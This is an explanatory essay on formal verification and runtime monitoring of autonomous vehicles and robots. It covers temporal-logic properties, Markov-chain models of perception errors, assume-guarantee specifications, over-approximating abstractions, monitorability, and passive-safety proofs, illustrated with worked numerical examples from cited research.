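# Verifying Autonomous Systems under Uncertainty: Properties and Abstractions That Hold from Design into Operation

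## What is verified in an autonomous system, and what is uncertain about it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and decides for itself how to reach it. Examples include self-driving cars, inspection drones, underwater vehicles and household robots. A robot on an assembly line is usually not autonomous, however sophisticated, because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, and also list limited human intervention and unpredictable surroundings as features of autonomy.

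Verification means determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. (Determining whether those are the right requirements is called validation.) Engineers do most of this work at design time, before deployment, when they build models and carry out proofs and tests. The system then goes into operation in a real environment that may differ from the one its designers expected. Most of the difficulties in verifying autonomous systems arise from this move from design to operation.

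### Proof, simulation, testing and monitoring

Formal verification uses mathematics to examine every possible execution of a system. It produces either a proof that all executions satisfy the requirement or a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation. For some software, engineers can prove results about the program itself. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core whose developers proved it correct with the theorem prover Isabelle. For a car in traffic, engineers have to write a simplified model of the car and the road, and prove the requirement for the model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guarantee then concerns the model and not the actual system. Whether it also holds for the system depends on how the two are related.

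Simulation runs the system's software many times in a synthetic environment. It is useful where a failure in the real world would hurt someone, but it too depends on a model of that world. Testing the real system needs no such model, but it gives confidence only about conditions like those tested. Pinto cites an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that an autonomous car would have to drive some 10 billion miles to show with confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Leahy and colleagues note that this approach is circular, because collecting accident statistics on that scale means putting an unverified system on the road for a long time.

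A monitor is a program that checks a requirement, or a condition that a proof relied on, while the system is in operation. It checks only the current execution, and it can only detect problems. For example, a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as fast as they should, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, keep to less hazardous roads or stop.

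### The closed loop

Most autonomous vehicles have a similar architecture. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply measurements. Perception software turns these into a state estimate, which describes where the vehicle is and what is around it. Planning software chooses a route, then a manoeuvre, then a path, and control software translates the path into commands for the brakes, throttle and steering. The vehicle's movement changes what the sensors measure next. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

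Because of the loop, components that work well separately can fail together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with three simple functions: a planner generated paths, a safety system braked hard when the vehicle strayed from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept the vehicle from following its path, so the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could then stutter in the middle of an intersection. Analysis traced the fault to an unfortunate choice of parameters in the planned paths and found no inherent flaw in the software design.

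Consider a vehicle that must stop at least ten feet (about three metres) short of any pedestrian. The rule is one short sentence, yet it covers three activities that engineers describe in different ways:

- Perceiving is a matter of pixels and error rates. Nobody has a formula that separates the images containing a pedestrian from all other images, so engineers describe perception by how often it is right on a set of labelled examples.
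- Deciding is a matter of discrete rules: if perception reports a pedestrian ahead, choose the manoeuvre "stop".
- Braking is a matter of continuous quantities. A car travelling at speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 14 metres per second, roughly 50 km/h, and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is 14 metres.

Verification within any one of these descriptions may be feasible. According to Leahy and colleagues, the difficulty is in verifying across them, which is necessary for any claim about the whole vehicle.

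### Temporal properties, state models and Markov chains

A property is a precise statement about behaviour that is either satisfied or violated. Many of the properties that matter for autonomous systems concern time, and engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) contains a compact example for a pedestrian crossing:

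□(*p* → ¬*c*) ∧ ◇*t*

The square means "always" and the diamond "eventually". The formula requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing (*p*), the car is not on it (not *c*), and that the car reaches its target (*t*) at some point. Both halves are necessary, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the first, and a car that hits the pedestrian may satisfy the second. Properties of the "always" kind, which exclude something bad, are called safety properties; those that require something good to happen at some point are liveness properties. "Eventually" is often too weak, since a car that brakes a minute late still complies, so the requirement needs a deadline, such as "the brakes engage within half a second of the report".

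To check a property, engineers need a model of what the system can do. The simplest is a state model, which lists the situations the system can be in and the moves between them. A model of a traffic light might have two states, red and green, with a move from each to the other. For a car, a state might consist of its position and speed. Where the same action can lead to several next states, the model lists them all without their probabilities, and a proof has to cover every one. A Markov chain is a state model in which each move has a fixed probability that depends only on the present state. Engineers can use it to calculate how likely a property is to hold.

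Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, model a car approaching a stationary pedestrian. They divide the road into 65 cells and put the pedestrian on the pavement beside cell 57, so the car has to stop on cell 56. At each step, perception correctly reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, and wrongly reports "other object" with probability 2/15 or "empty" with probability 3/15. The control software treats every report as true. It brakes for a pedestrian, slows to a crawl for an object, and speeds up when the report is "empty". The speed can change by only one unit per step. For each state and each possible report, the method looks up the resulting move and adds the report's probability to the probability of that move. The result is a Markov chain that covers perception,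 decision and motion together.

Starting at ten cells per step, the car has just enough road to stop if it slows down at each of ten steps. In the first nine steps, a report of either "pedestrian" or "other object" slows the car, and their combined probability is 12/15. The last report must be "pedestrian", which has a probability of 10/15. So although perception is right two times in three, the probability of stopping in the right place is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, which misplaces the decimal point.) At lower starting speeds the odds are better because the car takes more readings and has more chances to recover from a wrong one.

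### Randomness and ignorance

The calculation depends on having the figure of 10/15, and no such figure exists for much of what can go wrong on a road. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a car to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the same force is applied to the car repeatedly, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time. This randomness, called aleatoric uncertainty, has a probability distribution, and for practical purposes further study cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, as when engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. They have no reason to treat 1,000 kg as likelier than 960 kg, and weighing the car would reduce the uncertainty.

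Randomness and ignorance can also occur together. If engineers have tested a detector on only a few images, they may know just that its success rate lies within a range. They are then partly ignorant about a random process, and a cautious analysis uses the worst value in the range.

Both kinds of uncertainty occur throughout the loop. Sensors add thermal noise to their signals, which engineers can characterise statistically, but an attacker may also have tampered with a sensor in a way that no noise model covers. In perception, the error rate on test images is a probability, but it is of little use for predicting errors on a kind of image that was missing from the test. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, mention people carrying umbrellas, new types of road furniture, and a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus, which a system might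 mistake for a pedestrian crossing the road.

Some planning methods choose among actions at random by design. Decision-making is also uncertain because of missing knowledge, since the planner's internal model leaves out detail to keep the computation manageable and becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts. The longest time a planning algorithm might take can also be hard to establish. In the vehicle's physics, the varying speed is an example of randomness and the unknown mass is an example of missing knowledge.

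Other agents are perhaps the hardest case. *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) represents a pedestrian on the pavement by two Markov chains, one for a person who means to cross and one for a person who does not. Movements within each chain are random, and the car does not know which chain applies. Pinto adds that other agents learn and adapt in response to the system's own behaviour, so the rules governing the environment can change, unlike the laws of physics.

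This distinction matters because engineers already have good tools for uncertainty they can characterise, such as noise or equipment failures with known causes. By Pinto's figures, duplicate sensors, safety margins and strict timing have helped reduce the probability of losing control of a commercial aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Pinto thinks that ignorance seems to predominate in autonomous systems, and that those tools are no longer enough.

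### Assumptions and guarantees

To keep track of what a proof depends on, engineers can give every component a specification that states an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. Farrell and colleagues consider this a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. For the car that must stop ten feet short, with a stationary pedestrian and a top speed of 14 metres per second, the specifications might be as follows.

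| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight and a clear view | It reports every pedestrian ahead at a distance of 25 metres or more |
| Decision | Perception reports the pedestrian | The brakes engage within half a second, during which the car covers at most 7 metres |
| Braking | Dry road | The car stops within a further 14 metres |

The guarantee in one row supplies the assumption in the next. The car uses at most 21 of the 25 metres and stops four metres short, which satisfies the rule. The remaining assumptions are about the outside world: daylight, a clear view and a dry road. Car makers call the set of conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles to 28 metres and the car can hit the pedestrian, even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes a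 dry road.

With this pattern, engineers can also verify each component by whatever method suits it and then combine the results, as researchers have done for four components of an autonomous rover. But the combined result is only as reliable as its least reliable assumption. Badithela and colleagues observe that correctness guarantees for control software rely heavily on perfect input from perception, which most real systems lack.

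### Why the IEEE working group names uncertainty and context

The paper by Leahy and colleagues presents the consensus of a working group of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. The group's members come from industry, universities and government, and its conclusions are expert opinion rather than experimental results. The group traces the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems to two related sources, uncertainty and context.

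The group uses "uncertainty" mainly to mean ignorance. Engineers verify requirements against models, but they cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know exist, so they have to rely on expectations about what could happen. The problem is worst when a system operates in a setting it was not designed for, when the setting changes over time, or when the system itself changes the setting. Even if engineers could anticipate that something unexpected will occur, they would still have to define how the system should respond.

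Context refers to the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision. Designers of conventional software could deal with the obligations these create once, at design time, and leave them outside verification. When the system makes its own decisions, whether it meets those obligations depends on what it decides and in what situation, so engineers have to turn them into requirements on behaviour that they can check. Such obligations can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two official driving handbooks from Singapore, one of which advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road with such a line, a car cannot pass a badly parked vehicle and follow both rules. People expect a human driver to do something reasonable, but it is very difficult to write down what "reasonable" means as a requirement.

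The two sources of uncertainty combine inside the system, which usually has to maintain its own simplified model of its surroundings and circumstances to make decisions. According to the working group, it is not clear how anyone could verify that this model is correct.

### Change and learning

The report by Farrell and colleagues, which grew out of a June 2024 workshop of about 30 researchers and practitioners, puts more weight on change over a system's lifetime. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) had already found that assurance holds only in its intended context, and not once and for all. The later report adds that requirements change as well as the environment. Experience in operation, new regulation and shifts in public attitudes can all lead people to revise the properties they want from a system already in use. Evidence gathered for the old properties may then be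 of limited use for the new ones. The report recommends architectures that let engineers re-verify the part that has changed without starting again.

Learning complicates this further. The report favours systems that respond to uncertainty by adjusting their behaviour as new knowledge becomes available, preferably in real time, but it acknowledges that this adaptation can make them less predictable and harder to assure. Components trained on data are hard to verify even when they stay fixed after training, because they contain no explicit rules for an engineer to inspect and their behaviour is highly sensitive to the data. The properties to verify can also be hard to define for a learning system. The report's examples range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to being polite and letting people pass "when culturally appropriate".

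## When does a result proved about a model hold for the real system?

A proof that a car stops in time is usually a proof about a model of the car. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives the condition under which such a result also holds for the real car. The condition involves four things: the model *m*; the design-time material *x* that engineers used with it, such as test logs or training data; the real system *w*; and its operating conditions *e*, such as weather and lighting.

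### The transfer condition

An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of the model and the design data. Engineers can establish it by proof or calculation without reference to any particular vehicle. An operational guarantee, *G*, is a claim about the real system in its real conditions, and observation could show it to be false. An assumption, *A*, links the two sides. With ⊨ read as "satisfies", the condition is:

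(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

If the model and its design data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

In the example of the car that must stop for a pedestrian, the model *m* is a car with constant deceleration, and *x* is the log of brake tests used to set that deceleration. The abstract guarantee is that the modelled car, travelling at 14 metres per second, stops within 14 metres. The real system *w* is one particular car, and *e* is the road under it today. The assumption is that the real car slows at least as hard as the modelled one. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, this assumption is false, although the abstract guarantee still holds for the model.

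When an assumption is false, engineers lose their reason to believe the operational guarantee, but the guarantee may still hold, and an accident need not follow. On the same wet road, a car that brakes from 9 metres per second stops within 12 metres.

Li and colleagues require that an assumption could be either true or false. They reject statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would count as a violation. An assumption must also be useful in practice. If it merely repeated the operational guarantee ("the car stops within 14 metres"), the condition would hold trivially. Engineers should be able to check the assumption before the outcome is known, as they can measure a road's grip before a pedestrian steps out. Some assumptions concern all four elements at once, such as the assumption that operational data follow the same distribution as design data.

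### Why a model may allow too much but not too little

One way to connect a model to the real system is to build an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. For example, suppose a delivery robot approaching a stop line covers a quarter of the remaining distance each second, so a distance of *d* metres becomes 0.75*d*. The robot can be at infinitely many distances from the line, so an engineer groups these distances into four states and works out which states can follow which.

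| State | Distance to the line | Distance one second later | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 20 to 40 m | 15 to 30 m | Far, Middle |
| Middle | 10 to 20 m | 7.5 to 15 m | Middle, Near |
| Near | 0 to 10 m | 0 to 7.5 m | Near |
| Over | Past the line | – | – |

The safety property is that the robot never crosses the line. No move in the table leads from Far, Middle or Near to Over, so no path that starts in one of those three states reaches Over. The result also holds for the robot because every real run has a matching path in the model. The robot's starting distance lies in one of the states, and its movement in each second corresponds to a move in the table. If the robot crossed the line, the matching path would reach Over, and no such path exists. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues,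 2026) gives the two requirements behind this argument. The model's states must cover every real state, including every starting state, and every real one-step move must have a counterpart in the model.

Now suppose the floor is wet and the robot slides up to a metre further each second. From one metre before the line, it can end up 25 centimetres past it. The real robot can then move directly from Near to Over, a move the model doesn't include. A model checker, the program that searches all paths through the model, still reports that the property holds. That is correct for the model, but the engineer cannot tell from the result that a move is missing.

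Suppose instead that the engineer adds the move from Near to Over as a precaution, but the robot has good tyres and never slides. The model checker reports the path Far, Middle, Near, Over, which the robot cannot follow. This false alarm wastes the engineer's time and leaves a true property unproved, but nobody relies on a false guarantee. For this reason, engineers of safety-critical systems prefer a model that allows too many moves to one that allows too few. But this protection covers only claims about all paths. If the engineer shows that *some* path in the model reaches a charging point, the robot may still be unable to get there, because that path may use a move the robot cannot make.

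"Eventually" properties are especially prone to false alarms. In the table, Far can follow Far, so the model allows the robot to stay far away for ever. The model checker therefore rejects the claim that the robot eventually comes within 10 metres of the line. The real robot starts at 40 metres and moves to 30, then 22.5, then about 17, so it leaves Far within three seconds. This calculation lets the engineer safely rule out staying in Far for ever. Peper and colleagues list removing such behaviour without justification as a typical error of inexperienced model-builders.

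Another of those errors is to translate the property carelessly. If the engineer had merged Near and Over into a single state, "within 10 metres of the line on either side", that state would contain both permitted and forbidden positions. To be safe, the engineer would have to count the whole state as a violation, and would get another false alarm. Splitting the state at the line removes the false alarm, though each split makes the model larger. Tools can automate this kind of repair. They compare a reported path with the real dynamics, find the step where no real run can follow it, and split a state there.

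Peper and colleagues measured how many safe starting states a cautious model can fail to verify. They simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and divided its positions and headings into 216,000 states. With the simplest way of calculating moves, the model checker verified about 22% of the starting states that a separate, finer analysis found to be safe. For a simple linear system, the figure was 93%. A tighter calculation, combined with justified removal of the loops, raised the vehicle's figure to 40%. Finding the moves by sampling raised it to 63%, but sampling can miss a rare real move, so part of this gain comes from accepting a statistical guarantee instead of a certain one.

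The same idea extends to models with probabilities. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) calls the required match between model and system a probabilistic simulation relation. It shows that where this relation holds, the probability calculated on the model is a lower bound for the real system under the corresponding controller. Where a model made of separate states cannot match continuous motion exactly, engineers can instead bound the distance between the two, as *S³* (2026), a paper on tuning such models, describes. If a model is accurate to within 30 centimetres and the modelled robot always stops 50 centimetres short of the line, the real robot does not cross it.

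### The driver who presses both pedals

No equation like 0.75*d* describes the world outside a vehicle, so engineers often have to judge which behaviours to include in the model. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the risk with a cruise control. Its agent, the program that makes its decisions, applies explicit rules to "beliefs", which are entries that the sensing software adds or removes. The agent can hold four beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating.

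The most cautious model of the environment can give the agent any of the sixteen combinations of these beliefs after every action. This is an over-approximation, since whatever happens on the road reaches the agent as one of the sixteen. Ferrando and colleagues call it an unstructured abstraction. Its drawback is that the model checker has to explore many cases. Engineers can reduce the number by using a structured abstraction, which leaves out combinations they do not expect, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once.

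Suppose the cruise control has a fault that makes it crash whenever both pedals are down. The structured model never presents that combination to the agent, so the proof succeeds. When a real driver presses both pedals, the system crashes. In terms of the transfer condition, the abstract guarantee is true, but the operational guarantee fails because the assumption about drivers is false. The omitted combination is like the robot's missing move from Near to Over.

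Ferrando and colleagues address this problem by using the same written assumptions about the environment for both model checking and runtime monitoring. They write the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that specifies which sequences of events may occur. One program translates the formula into an environment for the model checker. Another runs it as a monitor, which follows events in the real system and reports an error as soon as the formula does not permit one. If this happens during testing, engineers correct the formula and repeat the proof. After deployment, the system needs a way to respond, such as handing control to a person or a failsafe system.

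In their experiment, they assumed that the driver never uses both pedals together and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions leave ten of the sixteen combinations. They then proved that, once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes so again or brakes. The proof took 4,906 states and 32 minutes with the unstructured model, compared with 1,677 states and about 8 minutes with the structured one. The gain was larger in a later case study, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model checker ran out of memory on the unstructured model and finished in 51 seconds on the structured one.

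The two-pedal crash is a thought experiment, but the 2018 paper also describes a crash in a motorway simulator. The researchers changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. This made the property false in the unstructured model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking, but it remained true in the structured model, which excludes such drivers. In the simulator, the researchers could crash the car by accelerating in unsafe conditions, and the monitor logged the violation when the unsafe acceleration began.

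In that run the monitor recorded the problem but did nothing to prevent the crash. The monitor was fast, taking about half a millisecond per event in the later study, however long the system had been running. But a warning that arrives together with the dangerous act may still leave little time to respond. The monitor can also warn when there is no danger. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver who presses both pedals may do no harm.

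A more serious limitation is that the monitor receives the same beliefs as the agent and has no independent information about the road. If the sensing software wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate and the driver does so, the driver has broken no rule and the monitor reports nothing. The remedy also depends on the two translations of the formula having the same meaning, which the researchers had not proved in 2018 and listed as future work. If the model checker's environment left out a combination that the monitor permits, that combination would be neither verified nor reported.

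### What a proof about an agent's choices establishes

Checking an agent's decisions separately from the world makes the problem small enough to examine completely. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. There are only four cases to check. When there is an obstacle on a path, the agent will violate the property by driving on if the programmer has given the path rule priority. According to Dennis, the method typically finds mistakes like this, in which several things happen at once.

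The model checker in this work runs the agent's actual program, so the result does not depend on the accuracy of a separate model of that program. The result covers every combination of beliefs that the modelled environment supplies. Because the property describes only what the agent "believes" and will "try" to do, the proof does not establish that the sensors detect the obstacle, that the brakes respond, or that the car stops in time. But if the car hits an obstacle that the agent believed was there, engineers can conclude that the fault lies in carrying out the decision, not in making it.

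Engineers have to combine this result with others to reach a conclusion about the whole system. Dennis describes a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another automatically behind a human driver. One proof, about the agent's program, shows that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. A second proof uses a model with clocks and a simplified agent, and shows that whenever a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle ahead has already made room. Together they imply that no vehicle starts to join before there is room for it, provided that a vehicle believes the leader has agreed only when it has received that agreement.

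Combining verification results can hide gaps between them. For a search-and-rescue rover, Dennis and colleagues specified that one agent must choose the location with the strongest heat signal, whatever the locations are. The model checker proved this only for particular positions written into the test environment. The proof about the whole rover used the general claim, so it assumed that the result also held for all other positions.

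### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues examined how often researchers state such assumptions. They took 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, applying 637 labels in total.

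| Group of assumptions | Examples | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The form of the model, its accuracy, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other agents, human behaviour, faults | 19.0% |
| Physical | Dynamics, limits of the actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Measurement noise, reliability of detection | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or guarantees that a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts within a stated region, so two methods that both count as "safe" may cover different situations.

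The figures are weaker evidence about perception than they appear. The researchers assigned the tags by hand, and they warn that the broad "system abstraction" tag, which accounts for 35.5%, may have absorbed assumptions about sensing, perception or neural networks. The sample leaves out papers without an obvious guarantee, as well as work on human interaction, scheduling and security, and it probably contains too few studies of perception and of deployed systems. Authors short of space may also omit assumptions that they did check. The survey covers the assumptions that authors write down and doesn't measure how often those assumptions hold on the road. Even so, anyone applying a published guarantee to a real vehicle has to know what it requires of the sensors, and the survey suggests that papers often omit this.

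Li and colleagues recommend that authors state these requirements as numbers, for example limits on noise and delay, and show how the guarantee changes as the limits loosen. For guarantees that involve chance, they propose a standard form:

Pr<sub>data</sub>[ Pr<sub>runs</sub>[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − *α* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

The inner probability is over runs of the system in operation, and the outer probability is over the data that engineers collect at design time. With *α* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, at least 95% of possible datasets would yield a system that meets its guarantee in at least 99% of runs.

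One cited example of a well-stated sensing assumption comes from a safety proof for a controller that sometimes loses measurements. The proof assumes that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing, which an onboard program can check by counting.

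## Which properties can be both proved in advance and checked in operation?

An onboard monitor can count missing measurements because the count depends only on what has already happened in the current run. Many properties that engineers prove at design time also depend on what happens later or in other runs, so a monitor cannot always determine whether they hold, however good its sensors are.

### What an unfinished run can show

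A monitor checks only the current run, and only up to the present. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes monitoring as giving up completeness in exchange for working on systems too large for an exhaustive proof.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines a monitor's verdict as "satisfied" if the property holds however the run continues, "violated" if it fails however the run continues, and "not yet known" otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) proves that "satisfied" and "violated" are permanent, since further observations only rule out continuations.

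Suppose a delivery robot has three requirements. The table gives the verdict on each after four different partial runs.

| Observed so far | Never collide | Eventually arrive | Arrive within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds of driving | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 30 seconds of driving, with a collision at second 20 | Violated | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Arrival at second 45, no collision | Not yet known | Satisfied | Satisfied |
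| 61 seconds of driving, no arrival or collision | Not yet known | Not yet known | Violated |

"Never collide" is a safety property, meaning that every run that violates it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. A monitor cannot confirm "never collide" while the robot is still in service, because a collision may always come later. If a trip has a definite end, engineers can limit the property to that trip, and the monitor can return "satisfied" once the robot has parked.

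"Eventually arrive" is a liveness property because, whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies it. A robot that has not arrived after a week may still arrive, so no observation can refute the property. An arrival confirms it, however. It is therefore also a co-safety property, which means that every run that satisfies it does so at some finite point.

"Arrive within 60 seconds" is both a safety and a co-safety property, and the monitor reaches a definite verdict by the deadline. Amjad and colleagues prove that the properties belonging to both classes are exactly those that a monitor can decide on every run. The result assumes that every observation is followed by another. If the robot's computer freezes at second 40, no message arrives at second 60, so in practice the monitor needs its own clock.

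A model checker can prove some properties that a monitor can neither confirm nor refute. One example is "every request eventually receives an answer". An unanswered request may still get its answer, and a system that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one. The cruise-control property that Ferrando and colleagues proved, that the car always eventually believes it is safe again or brakes, has a similar form. If engineers add a five-second deadline for each answer, the monitor can at least report the first late one.

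A monitor can also give provisional verdicts. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far, and violated so far. For "never collide", "satisfied so far" is a sensible verdict. Amjad and colleagues show that provisional verdicts can mislead. If a warning light must keep flashing forever and is flashing correctly, one common method switches between "satisfied so far" and "violated so far" with every flash.

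### Probabilities, true states and social rules

In an earlier example, a Markov chain gave a car with unreliable perception a probability of about 0.09 of stopping in the right place. If the car stops there on its next run, that is a little surprising but doesn't refute the figure, because a single run is compatible with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. To check the figure, engineers need records of many runs under comparable conditions, and even those give only an estimate with a margin of error. During a single run, a monitor can check only the conditions the figure depends on, such as daylight.

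Properties of the true state raise a different problem because the monitor receives only an estimate of that state. "Never come within three metres of a pedestrian", for example, concerns the real distance. If engineers have shown that the estimated distance is never wrong by more than half a metre, the monitor can check that the estimate stays at or above 3.5 metres. Without such a bound, an estimate above the threshold is little evidence that the pedestrian is really more than three metres away.

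A monitor can sometimes infer a fact it cannot observe. In Bollig's method, the monitor checks all runs of a system model that match its observations, and gives a definite verdict only if the verdict is the same for all of them. Suppose a sensor fault is invisible but always switches on a warning light that nothing else switches on. The monitor then detects every fault eventually, though there may be no limit on the delay. If faulty and healthy runs produce identical observations, no monitor can tell them apart. The inference relies on the model, so a wrong model can produce a wrong verdict.

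Observations can also be lost or altered on their way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and lost drone telemetry that causes spurious readings. They propose a logic for determining which properties a monitor can still check when a channel loses, swaps, corrupts or repeats observations. If two messages are swapped, for example, the monitor can still detect that a collision occurred, but it may wrongly report that the brakes came on before the obstacle appeared. If a message is lost, the monitor may miss the collision altogether.

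With social and ethical requirements, the difficulty comes earlier. "Be polite" does not name an event that a monitor could observe, so engineers first have to turn it into a rule with observable conditions. One format is the SLEEC rule, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such a rule as a default response to a situation, possibly followed by exceptions. A politeness rule for a hospital robot might be: "When a person is standing in a doorway, wait at least 1.5 metres away, unless an alarm is sounding, in which case ask the person to make way."

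The robot must be able to detect the person and the alarm, and to speak. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), which applies the format to an assistive robot called ALMI, therefore includes a step for adding any capabilities the rules require but the robot lacks. Software tools then check the rules for faults, in pairs and as a whole set. The monitor can then check whether the robot followed the doorway rule, but people still have to judge whether following it is polite.

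### Passive safety

"Never collide" is easy to state and a monitor can refute it, but engineers often cannot prove it even for a model. A robot that has stopped in a corner can do nothing about a vehicle that drives into it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, note that a proof of "no collision" usually has to assume sensible behaviour from everyone else. They prove several weaker properties, among them passive safety, which requires that no collision occur while the robot itself is moving. With *v* for the robot's speed and *d* for its distance from an obstacle, the property is:

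*v* ≠ 0 → *d* > 0

The proof assumes only that obstacles have a maximum speed *V*; they may move in any direction and change course at any time. It also requires known limits on the robot's acceleration *A*, braking power *b* and the time *ε* between control decisions.

Take a robot that travels at 2 metres per second, accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, brakes at 2, and makes a decision every tenth of a second. In the worst case, it accelerates until the next decision and covers about 0.2 metres. It then brakes from 2.1 metres per second, which takes 1.05 seconds and another 1.1 metres. During those 1.15 seconds, an obstacle with a top speed of 1 metre per second comes 1.15 metres closer. The robot may therefore accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is more than about 2.46 metres away. The general formula for this distance is:

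*v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

If no new path passes the test, the robot brakes along its previous path, which has already passed. Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that a robot following this procedure is passively safe for all values of the symbols.

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) checked the same property in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, using UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata (state models with clocks). Their robot can be idle, accelerating, driving, braking or stopped. An approaching obstacle can change speed at every move, up to an assumed maximum. The robot adds its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover while the robot brakes, and a buffer for position data that arrive one time step late. If the total is at least the distance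 to the obstacle, the robot slows down, changes lane or stops. The formula checked in UPPAAL requires the robot's speed to be zero in every reachable state where an obstacle is immediately ahead in the same lane. The property holds as long as no obstacle exceeds the assumed maximum speed.

Aniculaesei and colleagues' monitor checks an assumption about obstacle speed, because a monitor for passive safety would raise the alarm only at the moment of impact. In their tests, they assumed that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 metres per second. When an obstacle within a certain radius exceeds that speed, the robot brakes to a stop.

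This helps only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to stop and allows 0.4 metres for the obstacle's movement in that time. An obstacle travelling at 0.5 metres per second would cover one metre, so the monitor has to detect the excess speed while there are still 0.6 metres to spare. In the simulation, the robot still hit obstacles that were too fast, even with a large radius. With too small a radius, it also hit obstacles that kept to the assumed speed. A suitable radius reduced collisions and kept the robot safe in some conditions outside the assumption.

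The simulation differed from the verified model in other ways. The researchers translated the model into Python by hand, and they left out lane changes. They acknowledge that the translation needs verification.

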